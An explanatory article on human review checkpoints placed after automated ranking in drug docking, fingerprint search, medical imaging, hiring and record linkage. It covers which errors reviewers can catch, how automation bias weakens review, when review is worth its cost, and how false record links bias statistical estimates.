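# Expert review checkpoints after automated ranking: what they catch and how automation bias weakens them

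## How an automated ranking pipeline works and where a human sign-off sits

An expert review checkpoint is a point in a partly automated process where work stops until a qualified person approves, rejects or chooses among the items software has selected. Laboratories, police forces, hospitals and employers use these checkpoints when software can score far more items than anyone could read, and when the next step is too expensive or important to base on the score alone.

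Suppose a pool of 10,000 items contains 50 good ones, such as molecules that would bind to a protein or applicants who would do the job well, but nobody knows which they are. In the ranking stage, software scores every item and sorts the pool by score. The top 100 form the candidate list, which an expert reads, and this review is the checkpoint. The cut-off here is rank 100, though it could be a minimum score, and the 9,900 items below it go to a discard pile that no one reads. Items the expert approves move to the downstream stage, where the costly or consequential work happens, such as a chemical synthesis, an interview or an arrest.

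In an invented example, 30 of the 50 good candidates make the list, along with 70 bad ones. The ranking stage has therefore produced 70 false accepts (bad candidates passed on) and 20 false rejects (good candidates dropped). The expert then rejects 56 of the 70 bad candidates and, by mistake, 2 of the 30 good ones, but recovers none of the 20 false rejects. That leaves 42 candidates to go downstream, 28 of them good. The hit rate, the share of candidates passed on that prove good when tested, rises from 30% to 67%. The catch rate, the share of the machine's false accepts that the reviewer rejects, is 56 out of 70, or 80%. If a place on the list counts as the machine's recommendation, each of the 58 rejections is an override, a decision that departs from that recommendation.

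Whether false matches or missed matches do more harm depends on how the records will be used. *Quality assessment in data linkage* (Doidge, Christen and Harron, 2021) gives two examples from health records. Someone tracing people exposed to an infectious disease wants every possible match and can remove the wrong ones later. Someone using the same records to contact patients about a sensitive condition needs to avoid false matches, even if that means missing some true ones.

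### Where such pipelines run

Molecular docking searches a chemical library by computer. A program tries each molecule in a protein's binding site, in up to millions of positions and shapes, and scores the fit. Chemists then decide which of the high-scoring molecules to buy or make for laboratory testing.

Fingerprint search usually starts from a latent print, a mark left unintentionally by an unknown person. The system searches a database for the most similar prints and returns them for an examiner to compare with the latent print. Face search does the same with a photograph. Either search can lead to an arrest.

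In medical image reading, software marks or scores scans for signs of disease. In the breast-screening example in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026), the software flags likely abnormalities on a mammogram, and a radiologist reviews the image, considers the patient's history and decides whether to recommend further tests.

Résumé-scoring software gives each job application a score for how well it appears to fit the job. A recruiter reads the highest-scoring applications and picks people to interview.

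### Four tasks that share the name "review"

Sometimes the expert has a single yes or no to give for the entire list. Reading all of it is one way to decide, and sampling is another. Record linkage, the work of finding which records refer to the same person, has a worked-out method for the sampling. Lam, Imaz Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Ambiguity-Aware Clerical Review*, treat the human checking of record pairs as drawing a random sample without replacement from a finite list. To estimate the share p of good items among N, within a margin w and at 95% confidence, a reviewer must read about

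n = z²p(1−p)N / (z²p(1−p) + w²(N−1)), with z = 1.96.

For the list of 100 above, with p at 0.3 and a margin of ten percentage points, that means sampling 45 items. For a list of 10,000, it means 81. Sampling therefore saves nearly all the reading on a long list but only about half on a short one. A verdict on the whole list also doesn't correct individual errors. If the reviewer approves the 100, all 70 bad candidates go through.

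Docking chemists can test only tens or hundreds of molecules, so they have to choose the best few. Bender, Gahbauer and colleagues (2021), in *A practical guide to large-scale docking*, expect the score to separate plausible molecules from a mass of implausible ones, but not to rank the plausible ones correctly. Even the top 0.1% of a billion-molecule library is a million molecules. They therefore rarely just take the top of the ranking. They run automatic filters over the best 300,000 to 1,000,000, group similar structures, keep the best-scoring member of each group, and then inspect up to 5,000 by eye for faults such as a strained shape. In the recent campaigns they list, laboratories tested between 10 and 590 molecules and confirmed 11% to 41% of them as hits. A chemist may also reject a good molecule because they have already picked a close relative.

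A fingerprint examiner can't simply pick the best candidate on the list, because there may well be no true match on it. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019), a US government evaluation of face-search software, explains that a system set to return a fixed number of candidates does so even when the database contains no picture of the person. Its false positive rate on such searches is 100%, and only the human reviewer can reject every candidate. NIST contrasts this with a watchlist, where operators set a high score threshold, most searches correctly return an empty list, and a person reviews the results only after an alarm. In a crime investigation, the threshold is zero and a person always reviews the results.

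An examiner's rejection of the candidates is not necessarily final, either. Under one laboratory's working instructions, the *Technical Procedure for the SAFIS/FBI Databases* (2026), the examiner checks the candidate list manually and records "Ident" or "Non-Ident". After a "Non-Ident", the system keeps the print and continues searching for a match.

In the tasks above, the expert reads the top-ranked items. In the remaining task, software automatically accepts the highest-scoring items and rejects the lowest-scoring ones, and the expert decides only the cases in between.

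### The three zones of record linkage

The standard model for that division of labour comes from record linkage, but its forerunner set aside no cases for human review. In 1959 Newcombe and colleagues used a computer to link 34,138 birth records from British Columbia to 114,471 marriage records. According to *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (Binette and Steorts, 2020), the program calculated how many times more likely a pair's pattern of agreement would be if the two records matched than if they did not, and linked the pair when that ratio passed a single threshold. It found about 98.3% of the true matches, and about 0.7% of its links were false.

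In *Theory for Record Linkage* (1969), Fellegi and Sunter added a second threshold. Their rule classifies each pair of records as a link, a possible link or a non-link. A person then reviews the possible links, a step that linkage workers call clerical review.

The rule needs two probabilities for each pattern of agreement. One is m, the probability that a truly matching pair shows the pattern; the other is u, the probability that a non-matching pair shows it. The designer also picks two tolerable error rates: μ, the share of non-matching pairs that the rule may link, and λ, the share of matching pairs that it may call non-links. The thresholds then follow in a few steps:

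1. Sort the patterns by the ratio m/u, highest first.
2. Go down from the top, adding up the u values, until the sum reaches μ. That point is the upper threshold, and everything above it is a link.
3. Go up from the bottom, adding up the m values, until the sum reaches λ. That point is the lower threshold, and everything below it is a non-link.
4. Send whatever lies between the two to clerical review.

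Fellegi and Sunter proved that no other rule with the same error rates leaves a smaller middle zone. They wanted it small because it requires "expensive manual linkage operations".

In an invented example, the surname agrees in 90% of matching pairs and 1% of non-matching pairs, the birth year in 90% and 2%, and the town in 80% and 10%. Each field agrees independently of the others, μ is 0.0002, and λ is 0.01.

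| Fields that agree | m | u | m/u | Zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.648 | 0.00002 | 32,400 | Link |
| Surname and birth year | 0.162 | 0.00018 | 900 | Link |
| Surname and town | 0.072 | 0.00098 | 73 | Clerical review |
| Birth year and town | 0.072 | 0.00198 | 36 | Clerical review |
| Surname only | 0.018 | 0.00882 | 2.0 | Clerical review |
| Birth year only | 0.018 | 0.01782 | 1.0 | Clerical review |
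| Town only | 0.008 | 0.09702 | 0.08 | Non-link |
| None | 0.002 | 0.87318 | 0.002 | Non-link |

In a run of 10,000 pairs, 100 of them true matches, the software links 83 pairs, about 2 of them wrongly, and dismisses 9,606, one of which is a match. The other 311 go to a clerk, who should find 18 matches among them.

Fellegi and Sunter point out that a designer who accepts higher error rates can also remove the clerk's review by bringing the two thresholds together, so that no pairs fall between them. With a single threshold below "birth year and town", the software links about 95 of the true matches and misses 5, but it also makes 31 false links instead of 2. Whether avoiding those extra errors justifies 311 readings depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

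Fellegi and Sunter's method is still used largely as they wrote it. *Validation of the Medicare-Enhanced Laboratory and Demographics (MELD™) Dataset*, a 2026 study that linked US insurance claims to medical records, set limits of 0.005 for false matches and 0.05 for missed ones, with clerical review for the pairs in between. *The promise of record linkage for assessing the uptake of health services*, a South African pilot, instead started with one threshold and sent the nearest 5%, 10%, 15% or 20% of pairs on either side of it to two independent reviewers, with a third to settle disagreements. In that design, researchers choose the width of the review band by deciding how much work to give the reviewers, without fixing the error rates in advance.

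The pipeline can send the clerk the wrong cases for two reasons. First, the promised error rates hold only if m and u are right, and Binette and Steorts note that the usual ways of estimating them assume the fields are independent. That assumption often fails, since relatives share a surname and often a town. Second, the score of a single pair doesn't show how many other candidates are equally strong, and a record with four strong candidates is much harder to judge than a record with one. Lam and colleagues therefore calculate an effective number of plausible candidates for each record and direct more of the checking to records where that number is high.

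### Checkpoint, monitoring, audit and appeal

People also use "human review" for arrangements that are not checkpoints. At a checkpoint, nothing goes forward if the reviewer does nothing. Baum and Laux call a required approval a gate and contrast it with a switch, where the system acts by default and a person may step in. Their example is two neighbouring levels on a well-known scale of automation. At one level the computer acts if the human approves, and at the next it acts unless the human vetoes within a set time. This one-level increase in machine authority reverses the effect of an absent or distracted reviewer.

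Monitoring a running system is a switch in this sense, because outputs take effect unless the monitor stops or changes them. The same job title can cover either arrangement. A hiring manager is a gate if no invitation can go out without their signature, and a switch if the software's choice stands unless they override it.

An audit comes after the decisions have taken effect, and its main use is to change how the system or its reviewers decide in future. A batch review on Friday is not an audit if the week's outputs are held until then, because the reviewer can still stop any of them.

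An appeal starts when someone affected by a decision, such as a rejected applicant, contests it. A reviewer then reopens that one case, perhaps with new evidence. Appeals are therefore a poor way to find errors that no one notices. No one appeals when a pipeline discards a molecule, and an applicant ranked 4,000th may never learn that software ranked the applications.

One pipeline can contain several of these arrangements. OSAC's *Best Practice Recommendations for the Use of Automated Biometric Identification Systems (ABIS)* (2026), a draft US standard for fingerprint laboratories, lets laboratories use score thresholds to decide some searches automatically, provided they have tested the thresholds and documented their error rates. A laboratory may also release a preliminary result before a qualified examiner has seen it, but with a warning that the result is not sufficient for an arrest,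 a warrant or charges. An examiner must complete a standard examination before an official decision, so human sign-off is required before an arrest but not before an investigative lead is released. Afterwards, the laboratory should audit a random sample of searches, with particular attention to low-scoring hits and high-scoring non-hits.

A gate guarantees only that a person acted. Baum and Laux count a mandatory signature as a gate even if it has become routine. The EDPS (2025), the European Union's data protection supervisor, warns that adding a human to a decision process does not by itself improve outcomes. The expert who read the 100 candidates at the start caught 80% of the bad ones. An expert with automation bias, who gives the machine's output more weight than the evidence warrants, could sign off the same list and catch far fewer.

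## Which ranking errors reach the reviewer and which never do

Even a reviewer with no automation bias sees mostly one kind of ranking error. Items that the software scores too high tend to reach the candidate list, while items that it scores too low tend to be discarded unread. An expert who judged the software by the list alone would therefore conclude that its only errors are overestimates.

### Why the top scores are too high

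Suppose that every score is the item's true value plus an error. The true values follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ, and the errors follow another with mean zero, independent of the true values. Over the whole pool, then, the errors cancel out. Let ρ be the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences in true value, so that a perfect scorer has a ρ of 1 and a useless one has a ρ of 0. Among the items with score s,

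expected error = (1 − ρ)(s − μ).

An item with a very high score usually has both a high true value and an error in its favor. On average, true value accounts for a fraction ρ of the score's distance from the mean, where ρ is true value's share of the score variance, and error accounts for the remaining 1 − ρ.

In an invented example, ρ is 0.5, the mean score is 50, and the standard deviation of the scores is 10.

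| Score | Expected error | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | −10 | 40 |
| 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 60 | +5 | 55 |
| 80 | +15 | 65 |

Items that score 80 have true values that average 65, with a standard deviation of 5. Only about one in 740 of these items has a true value of 80 or more.

Statisticians call this effect regression toward the mean. It makes the top scores too high, but a higher score still means a higher expected true value, so someone who knows only the scores can't improve on the ranking. To improve on it, a reviewer needs evidence that the score leaves out. *The impact of library size and scale of testing on virtual screening* (2025) reports laboratory results consistent with this. Among 1,521 molecules tested from a docking screen, hit rates and potency improved steadily with the docking score.

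The ranking still loses many good items. If the pool in this example holds 10,000 items and the list takes the top 100, the listed items have an average score of 77 and an average true value of 63, compared with a true value of 69 for a perfect scorer's list. Only about 27 of the 100 best items make the list. The other 73 or so are discarded, some because the software underrated them and some because overrated items took their places.

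### Rare errors in very large pools

As long as errors follow a bell curve, a larger pool gives a better list. With a million items, the 100th-ranked item in the example scores about 87 and has an expected true value of 69. With a billion items, those figures rise to 102 and 76. Docking shows the same benefit. In *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP*, Mailhot, Holland and colleagues (2026) compared two sets of 187 molecules that chemists had picked from screens against the same bacterial enzyme. The set from a library of 13.2 billion molecules contained 27 inhibitors above a fixed potency, compared with 11 in the set from a library of 1.7 billion.

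A rare error of a different kind can reverse that benefit. Suppose one item in ten million gets a score of 120 whatever its true value. A pool of a million contains 0.1 of these items on average, so about nine such pools in ten contain none, and a team that tested its software on a million items would probably never notice the fault. A pool of a billion contains 100 of them on average, enough to fill a list of 100, and they would outscore practically every ordinary item.

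A perfect reviewer could reject all 100, but would then have nothing to approve. The best ordinary items, with expected true values of 76 or more, start at rank 101, just below the cut-off. The rare errors therefore cause both false accepts and false rejects, and the reviewer can correct only the false accepts. In this example, a list of 200 would include the best ordinary items.

Real docking artifacts also gather at the very top of the ranking. In Mailhot and colleagues' experience, they start to appear above roughly the top one in a million. That region is a single molecule in a library of a million, but 13,200 molecules in a library of 13.2 billion, far more than a laboratory would normally make. In earlier screens against three proteins, including the σ2 receptor, Mailhot and colleagues put the best hit rates at around the top one in 100,000.

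### Molecules that "cheat" the scoring function

Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Artifacts from Large Library Docking*, tried to pick out these artifacts before anyone paid to make them. The molecules score extremely well because of a weakness in the calculation, but they don't bind. An artifact of one scoring method may not score well with another, so the team rescored the top-ranked molecules with a second method and looked for disagreement.

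Practical Fragments' *Catching virtual cheaters* (2024) describes how a team reanalyzed a screen that had docked 1.71 billion molecules against AmpC β-lactamase, an enzyme that helps bacteria resist antibiotics. Chemists had already made and tested more than 1,400 of the top-ranked molecules. The team rescored these with FACTS, which calculates the effect of the surrounding water differently, and plotted the new scores against the original ones. Most of the true hits fell in one cluster. Of the 268 molecules outside it, 262 showed no activity even at 200 micromolar, a concentration high enough to reveal quite weak inhibitors.

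The method also worked on older screens against other proteins, where it flagged 7% to 19% of the top-scoring molecules. The flagged group included no strong hits for six targets and one potent molecule for each of three others, so a laboratory that discards everything flagged will occasionally lose a valuable molecule.

Those tests used molecules with known results. For a new test, the team chose 128 very high-scoring molecules that no one had tried against AmpC, deliberately including both flagged and unflagged ones.

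| Second method's verdict | Tested | Inhibited AmpC | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as a likely artifact | 39 | 0 | 0% |
| Not flagged | 89 | 51 | 57% |

If a reviewer had rejected every flagged molecule, the hit rate would have risen from 40% to 57% without losing any inhibitors. The reviewer would have caught 39 of the 77 inactive molecules, or 51%. The other 38 looked plausible to both methods but still failed. Some of them may be the ordinary overestimates that the bell-curve model predicts, which a search for outliers is not designed to find. None of the 39 flagged molecules was an inhibitor, but with so few, the true hit rate among flagged molecules could be as high as about 7%.

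The choice of second method matters a lot. A slower physics-based calculation, AB-FEP, identified 37 of the 39 artifacts and flagged none of the confirmed hits. Another, GBMV, found at most 24 and wrongly flagged 9 true binders. A newer scorer doesn't necessarily rank the list better, either. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* compared docking with two neural networks on 1,293 tested AmpC molecules, of which 247 were inhibitors. Docking ranked a randomly chosen inhibitor above a randomly chosen inactive molecule about 77% of the time, compared with 68% for Boltz-2 and 61% for AlphaFold 3. A scorer that ranks less well overall could still expose artifacts if its worst errors fall on different molecules than the first scorer's.

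### Close non-matches in fingerprint databases

A fingerprint search can produce convincing false candidates even when the software works correctly. If the true source isn't in the database, the top candidate is the wrong person whose print looks most like the mark, and a larger database makes a strong resemblance more likely. Examiners call such a print a close non-match. Eldridge, De Donno and colleagues (2022), in *Coping with Close Non-Matches in Latent Print Comparison (re-)Training*, define it as a print from a different source that corresponds to the mark more closely than a randomly selected print would. They expect examiners to encounter more close non-matches as databases grow.

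*Fingerprint Error Rate on Close Non-Matches (CNMs)* (Koehler and Liu, 2020) measured how often close non-matches mislead experts, using a mandatory online proficiency test taken by examiners from 125 Chinese fingerprint agencies. The test included two close non-matches, in which the examiners saw eight points where the ridge details of the two prints agreed, followed by one where they did not. The examiners had five days to answer "identification", "exclusion" or "inconclusive", though the instructions discouraged "inconclusive", in keeping with Chinese casework.

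| Pair | False identifications | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First close non-match | 17 of 107 | 15.9% | 9.5% to 24.2% |
| Second close non-match | 27 of 96 | 28.1% | 19.4% to 38.2% |
| Both | 44 of 203 | 21.7% | 16.2% to 28.0% |

In their written comments, examiners who made a false identification often noted no important difference between the prints. A smaller number saw differences but dismissed them as artifacts of the impression.

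Examiners had already wrongly matched one of the two pairs in other tests. Eldridge and colleagues report that 11 of 124 examiners (9%) did so in a test by Neumann and colleagues, and 3 of 29 (10%) in a test by Liu and colleagues. Both rates are below Koehler and Liu's 15.9% but far from negligible.

Practising examiners do much better on ordinary search results. In *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches*, Hicklin and colleagues (2025) gave 156 examiners pairs of prints obtained by searching the FBI's national database. On the pairs from different people, only 0.2% of responses were false identifications, and one participant made most of them. The database is larger than the one used in a similar earlier study and can return prints that look much more alike, but Hicklin and colleagues found no evidence of a higher false identification rate.

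The two results are compatible because Koehler and Liu measured performance on two especially hard pairs, while Hicklin and colleagues averaged over many pairs of varying difficulty. If one non-matching pair in a hundred were as hard as Koehler and Liu's, and examiners made no errors on the rest, the average error rate would be only about 0.2%. The instructions probably matter too. In Hicklin and colleagues' test, examiners called 12.9% of the non-matching comparisons inconclusive and declared the mark unusable in another 17.2%. Koehler and Liu's figure is therefore a poor estimate of the error rate in everyday casework, but it suggests a serious risk of error when a search turns up a very close resemblance.

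Experts may also struggle to predict where close non-matches will occur. Eldridge and colleagues asked specialists to choose areas of skin likely to produce them, then tested examiners on the resulting pairs. The examiners made very few false identifications, and made more of them on the marks the specialists hadn't chosen. However, the participants knew the study was about close non-matches, so they were probably more cautious than usual.

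### What no reviewer of the list can catch

An expert has a chance to reject a docking artifact or a close non-match on the list, but can't rescue a good item below the cut-off because it doesn't appear there. CSAFE (2025), a US research centre for forensic statistics, reports a test in which examiners searched a fingerprint database that contained the sources of the test prints. When the search returned the right candidate, the examiners missed it only twice, and they made no false identifications. But they judged that 41% of the test prints had no match. Nearly all of those verdicts must have come from searches that failed to return the true source.

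How often the search misses the true source depends on the software and the prints. Biometric Update's *ELFT shows improvements in latent fingerprint biometrics accuracy* reports that the best algorithm in a US government evaluation failed to place the true source among the top five candidates in about 1.9% of searches. The rate fell to 0.35% for prints that came with extra feature data. These rates don't measure how well examiners read the lists, and CSAFE's near-perfect examiner results are little evidence of how well the search works. Estimating how many good items the software has dropped requires sampling the items it discarded or running searches with known answers.

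Chemists can usually tolerate more misses than fingerprint examiners, because a chemistry project may need only a few good starting points, whereas a fingerprint search usually has just one true source to find. In the 13.2-billion-molecule screen, about 50,000 molecules passed the score threshold. The team selected 303 and obtained 241, of which 106 inhibited the enzyme. If a tenth of the remaining 50,000 would have worked, the team left about 5,000 inhibitors untested. The missed molecules can still include the best one. In the earlier 1.7-billion-molecule screen, the most potent inhibitor ranked 391st by score among the molecules tested. A laboratory that had stopped at the top 187 would have found, at best, an inhibitor about half as potent.

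Some good items never receive a score. AmpC binds almost exclusively to negatively charged molecules, so Mailhot and colleagues docked only the 360 million molecules in their library that carry such a charge. This was a sensible way to save computation, but it kept any uncharged inhibitor off the list. Their search method, ChemSTEP, can leave out more. It docks a sample, looks for molecules similar to the best scorers, docks some of those, and repeats. After docking 0.5% of the library, it had found about 92% of the molecules that would have passed the threshold and left the other 8% unscored.

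Eldridge and colleagues note that the prints in fingerprint databases typically leave out the fingertips and the extreme sides of the fingers. A mark from one of those areas may have nothing to match, even when police have the right person's prints on file. Similarly, a recruiter can't select a strong candidate who never applied.

A fault shared by the whole list is harder to notice than a single odd candidate. If the software adds 20 points to every score, the ranking doesn't change and no item stands out. An expert may still recognise a shared fault that is visible in each item, such as an impossible chemical structure. But if a hiring program scores résumés for resemblance to past employees, and that resemblance is a poor guide to job performance, each application on the list may look like a good fit. To discover the problem, the recruiter would need performance records from people the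 program had ranked low. Docking has a similar weakness, because the program fits every molecule into the same model of the protein. Mailhot and colleagues used one shape of the enzyme where earlier screens had used four. If that shape had been wrong, all the predicted fits would have been unreliable, and a chemist comparing them would have had little reason to suspect it.

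## When a checkpoint is worth its cost

A reviewer can't recover candidates the software has discarded, so a checkpoint pays for itself only if the bad candidates it stops would have cost more than the review plus the value lost when the reviewer rejects good ones. The calculation needs seven numbers, shown here with values from an invented chemistry project.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
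| p | Share of the candidates on the list that are good | 0.25 |
| s | Chance that the reviewer passes a good candidate | 0.9 |
| f | Chance that the reviewer passes a bad candidate | 0.5 |
| C | Cost of putting one candidate through the downstream stage | $1,000 |
| H | Further harm done by a bad candidate that gets through | $0 |
| V | Value of a good candidate that gets through, before subtracting C | $5,000 |
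| R | Cost of reviewing one candidate | $50 |

Without a checkpoint, every candidate on the list goes downstream, where a good one brings in V − C and a bad one costs C + H. A reviewer changes that result only by rejecting something. Correct rejections make up a share (1 − p)(1 − f) of all candidates, and each saves C + H. Mistaken rejections make up a share p(1 − s), and each loses V − C. Every candidate costs R to read, whatever the verdict. So

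net gain per candidate reviewed = (1 − p)(1 − f)(C + H) − p(1 − s)(V − C) − R.

The factor 1 − f is the reviewer's catch rate. In the example, the reviewer saves 0.75 × 0.5 × $1,000 = $375 per candidate by rejecting bad molecules and loses 0.25 × 0.1 × $4,000 = $100 by rejecting good ones. Reading each candidate costs $50, so the net gain is $225 per candidate, or $22,500 for a list of 100.

Now suppose the reviewer mostly defers to the software, as some experts do in experiments, and passes 98% of the good molecules and 90% of the bad ones. Mistaken rejections now cost only $20 per candidate, but correct ones save only $75. The chemist's time still costs $50, so the gain falls to $5 per candidate, although the laboratory has the same sign-off on file.

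The gain also shrinks as the list improves, because the reviewer has fewer bad candidates to catch and more good ones to reject by mistake. With the more careful reviewer, the gain reaches zero when half of the candidates are good.

### When mistakes do serious harm

If each bad candidate that gets through instead does $20,000 of harm, as a wrongly merged medical record might, the careful reviewer's gain rises to $7,725 per candidate and the deferential reviewer's to $1,505. Even someone who rejected one candidate in ten at random, without reading any, would appear to gain $1,425 after subtracting the cost of the review.

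Those gains are large only because passing everything has become a terrible option.

| Policy | Net result per candidate |
|---|---|
| Pass everything | −$14,750 |
| Reject one in ten at random | −$13,325 |
| Deferential reviewer | −$13,245 |
| Careful reviewer | −$7,025 |
| Drop the whole list | $0 |

Dropping the list is better than using either reviewer. Review would become the best choice only if the careful reviewer caught about 95% of the bad candidates, instead of 50%. A fair evaluation therefore compares a checkpoint with the best option that needs no reviewer, which may be passing everything, dropping everything or raising the cut-off.

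*Evaluation of record linkage of two large administrative databases* gives a real example of that last option. It describes an attempt to link Brazilian stillbirth records to notifications of dengue during pregnancy. A strict threshold produced 125 links, of which 102 were correct, and a looser one produced 788, of which 114 were correct. The 663 pairs between the two thresholds contained only 12 true matches, so a clerk would have to read about 55 pairs to find each one.

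That could still be worth the money. Gupta, Kasthurirathne and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for a consistent and reproducible evaluation of manual review*, cite an estimate that a duplicate patient record costs an average of $1,100 in repeated tests and delayed care. At $2 a pair, a clerk could find a missing match for about $110. But a clerk who wrongly accepted 2% of the 651 false pairs would add 13 false links, more than the number of true links available. *Optimizing Patient Record Linkage in a Master Patient Index Using Machine Learning* likewise suggests that, for hospital records, it may be better to send reviewers fewer doubtful pairs and accept some missed matches, because reviewers make mistakes and false links are costly.

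### When places are limited

The formula assumes that rejecting a candidate saves the downstream cost, but often it doesn't, because the next candidate takes the rejected one's place. A laboratory with the budget to make 40 molecules will usually make 40, and a manager with five interview slots will usually fill them.

In that case the gain comes from filling the places with better candidates. If the reviewer passes a share q = ps + (1 − p)f of the list, the hit rate among passed candidates is p′ = ps/q, and

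net gain per place = (p′ − p)(V + H) − R/q.

The last term is R/q because the reviewer has to read 1/q candidates to fill one place. The table below shows the results with H back at zero and 40 places to fill. It adds a severe reviewer, who passes only 60% of the good molecules but also only 10% of the bad ones.

| Reviewer | Candidates read | Good molecules among the 40 | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
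| None | 0 | 10 | – |
| Deferential | 43 | 11 | $1,100 |
| Careful | 67 | 15 | $21,700 |
| Severe | 178 | 27 | $74,400 |

Under the original formula, the severe reviewer adds $225 per candidate, the same as the careful one. With a fixed number of places, the severe reviewer is worth more than three times as much, because another molecule takes the place of any that is wrongly rejected.

This works only if the replacements are about as promising as the candidates they replace. That is roughly true in a large docking screen, where thousands of molecules have similar scores. It is less likely to be true of a short list of job applicants, and in a fingerprint search, no other candidate can replace the true source.

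### How false links distort an analysis

A statistical program runs as easily on false links as on correct ones, but the false links distort the result, including what the correct links would have shown on their own.

Robach, van de Wiel and Hof (2026), in *FlexRL*, show how this happens in a linear regression. Suppose one file records x, another records y, and a share λ of the links join two different people. The slope in the linked data is then a weighted average:

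slope = (1 − λ) × (slope among true links) + λ × (slope among false links).

If the false links are random, the y in a falsely linked record is unrelated to x, so the slope among those records is zero. If λ is the share of links that are false, the estimated slope is therefore about (1 − λ)β, where β is the true slope.

For example, suppose each extra year of schooling goes with $1,000 more in annual income, and a researcher links school records to tax records with 20% of the links wrong. The estimated slope will be about $800, and collecting more records of the same quality will only bring the estimate closer to $800. If a clerk removed 80% of the false links and none of the true ones, the slope would rise to about $952. Removing only 10% of the false links would raise it to about $816.

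The rule depends on several assumptions:

- The wrong person's y is unrelated to x.
- x has the same mean and variance among the true links as among the false ones.
- The people whom the software linked correctly have the same slope as everyone the researcher wanted to study.

Statisticians have known since 1965 that mismatches can weaken an estimated relationship, a finding that *Estimation in exponential family Regression based on linked data* (2020) credits to Neter, Maynes and Ramanathan. In *Regression Analysis with Linked Data*, Lahiri and Larsen (2005) compared the effect to measurement error and derived an estimator that removes the bias if the researcher knows the probability that each pair is a true link. In the simplest case, the correction divides the estimate by that probability: $800 / 0.8 = $1,000.

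That makes statistical correction a possible substitute for review, but the researcher still needs a good estimate of λ. Robach and colleagues' software estimates it in two ways, either from the linkage scores or by adding made-up records and counting how many get linked. In a small simulation, both estimates for one linkage package were around 10% or less, although 51% of its links were false. Dividing by 0.9 would leave the slope at little more than half its true value. For most of the other packages, the estimates were much closer to the true rate.

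Mismatches are often not random, either. Linkage programs compare details such as age, sex and address, which tend to be related to the things researchers study. If the wrong person in the schooling example usually came from a similar neighborhood, the false links might have a slope of $500, and the overall estimate would be $900. *Relaxing the Assumption of Strongly Non-Informative Linkage Error in Secondary Regression Analysis* (2025) gives another example, a simulated file of 1,000 records in which people with high values of y are more likely to be mismatched. The distribution of y then differs between wrong and right links, which the simple rule doesn't account for.

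### Two studies that false links changed

*How Well Do Automated Linking Methods Perform?* (Bailey, Cole and colleagues, 2020) tested the effect on a question in economic history, how closely American sons' incomes followed their fathers'. The team took the birth certificates of 42,869 boys from Ohio and North Carolina and looked for the same people in the 1940 census. Two trained reviewers independently chose a match for each boy, or none, and three others settled disagreements. The team then linked the same boys with several widely used algorithms. When an algorithm disagreed with the reviewers, two people compared both links and other close candidates in a blind review. They rejected 15% to 37% of the links, depending on the algorithm.

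In the hand-reviewed links, sons' incomes were about 2.4% higher when their fathers' incomes were 10% higher, an elasticity of 0.24. One variant of an algorithm accepted common names, treated similar-sounding names as identical and kept tied candidates. About 69% of its links were false, and the elasticity fell to 0.11. A historian using those links would have concluded that a father's income mattered less than half as much as the hand-reviewed links suggest.

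If those mismatches had been random, the elasticity would have been about 0.07. But the false links also had a small elasticity of 0.05, compared with 0.23 among the true links. The weighted average is 0.31 × 0.23 + 0.69 × 0.05 = 0.11, which is what the team found.

In other cases, the share of false links did not reliably predict the error in the estimated elasticity. A simpler algorithm that used exact, uncommon names had 20% false links, so the random-mismatch rule predicts an elasticity of 0.19. The actual estimate was within 0.01 of the hand-reviewed one, partly because the wrong links still carried some information about the right father's income. The algorithm with the fewest false links, 15%, gave an elasticity 20% too low. Reweighting the sample to resemble the original birth certificates removed about half of that gap, so some of the error came from which people the algorithm had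 failed to link. The journal abstract by Bailey and colleagues gives the largest shrinkage as 29%, while their manuscript gives 20%.

Other economic historians are more optimistic about the algorithms. Abramitzky, Boustan and colleagues found in *Automated Linking of Historical Data* that several automated methods had false positive rates below 5%. If only 5% of links were random mismatches, an elasticity of 0.24 would shrink to about 0.23, and a reviewer would have little to correct. Error rates also vary with the records. Bailey and colleagues found fewer false links among Union Army veterans (10% to 24%) than among the birth certificates. A researcher deciding whether to pay for review should therefore check a sample of their own links before relying on anyone else's error rate.

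Rentsch, Harron and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of linkage quality on inferences drawn from analyses using data*, studied 405 people newly diagnosed with HIV in rural Tanzania to see who registered for care faster, those diagnosed at a clinic or those diagnosed in a village survey. Using links that fieldworkers had confirmed, they found that the clinic group registered at 4.98 times the rate of the survey group. They then repeated the analysis with links made by software alone, at four different thresholds. The predicted coefficient below is (1 − λ) times the confirmed one.

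| Links used | People linked | False links | Coefficient | Predicted | Ratio of rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed by people | 405 | – | 1.61 | – | 4.98 |
| Lowest threshold | 405 | 39% | 1.02 | 0.99 | 2.76 |
| Low | 359 | 35% | 1.20 | 1.04 | 3.32 |
| Medium | 235 | 26% | 0.86 | 1.20 | 2.37 |
| High | 106 | 10% | 0.53 | 1.44 | 1.70 |

The shrinkage rule works well at the lowest threshold, even though it comes from linear regression and this was a survival model, but it fails at the higher thresholds. The strictest threshold removed most of the false links but left so few people that the ratio could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.17 to 16.87, so raising the cut-off was not an easy substitute for human review here.

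### The limits of clerical review

Bailey and colleagues gave each reviewer about 30 hours of training and required close agreement with a set of known answers before the reviewer could start. Checks against genealogists' work suggest that about 4% of the resulting links were still false. That error rate would shrink a regression slope by only about 4%, but the team considers such methods too expensive for most projects.

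Reviewing only a sample takes less time, but it measures errors without removing most of them. The reduced review that Lam and colleagues designed for a file of 50,000 records still required clerks to check 34,263 pairs, about 7% of the candidates. At a minute a pair, that is more than 570 hours of work. In simulations, the review's estimate of the overall match rate was off by an average of 9 percentage points, compared with 4 for a review three times as large. Every clerk's decision was also assumed to be correct in those simulations.

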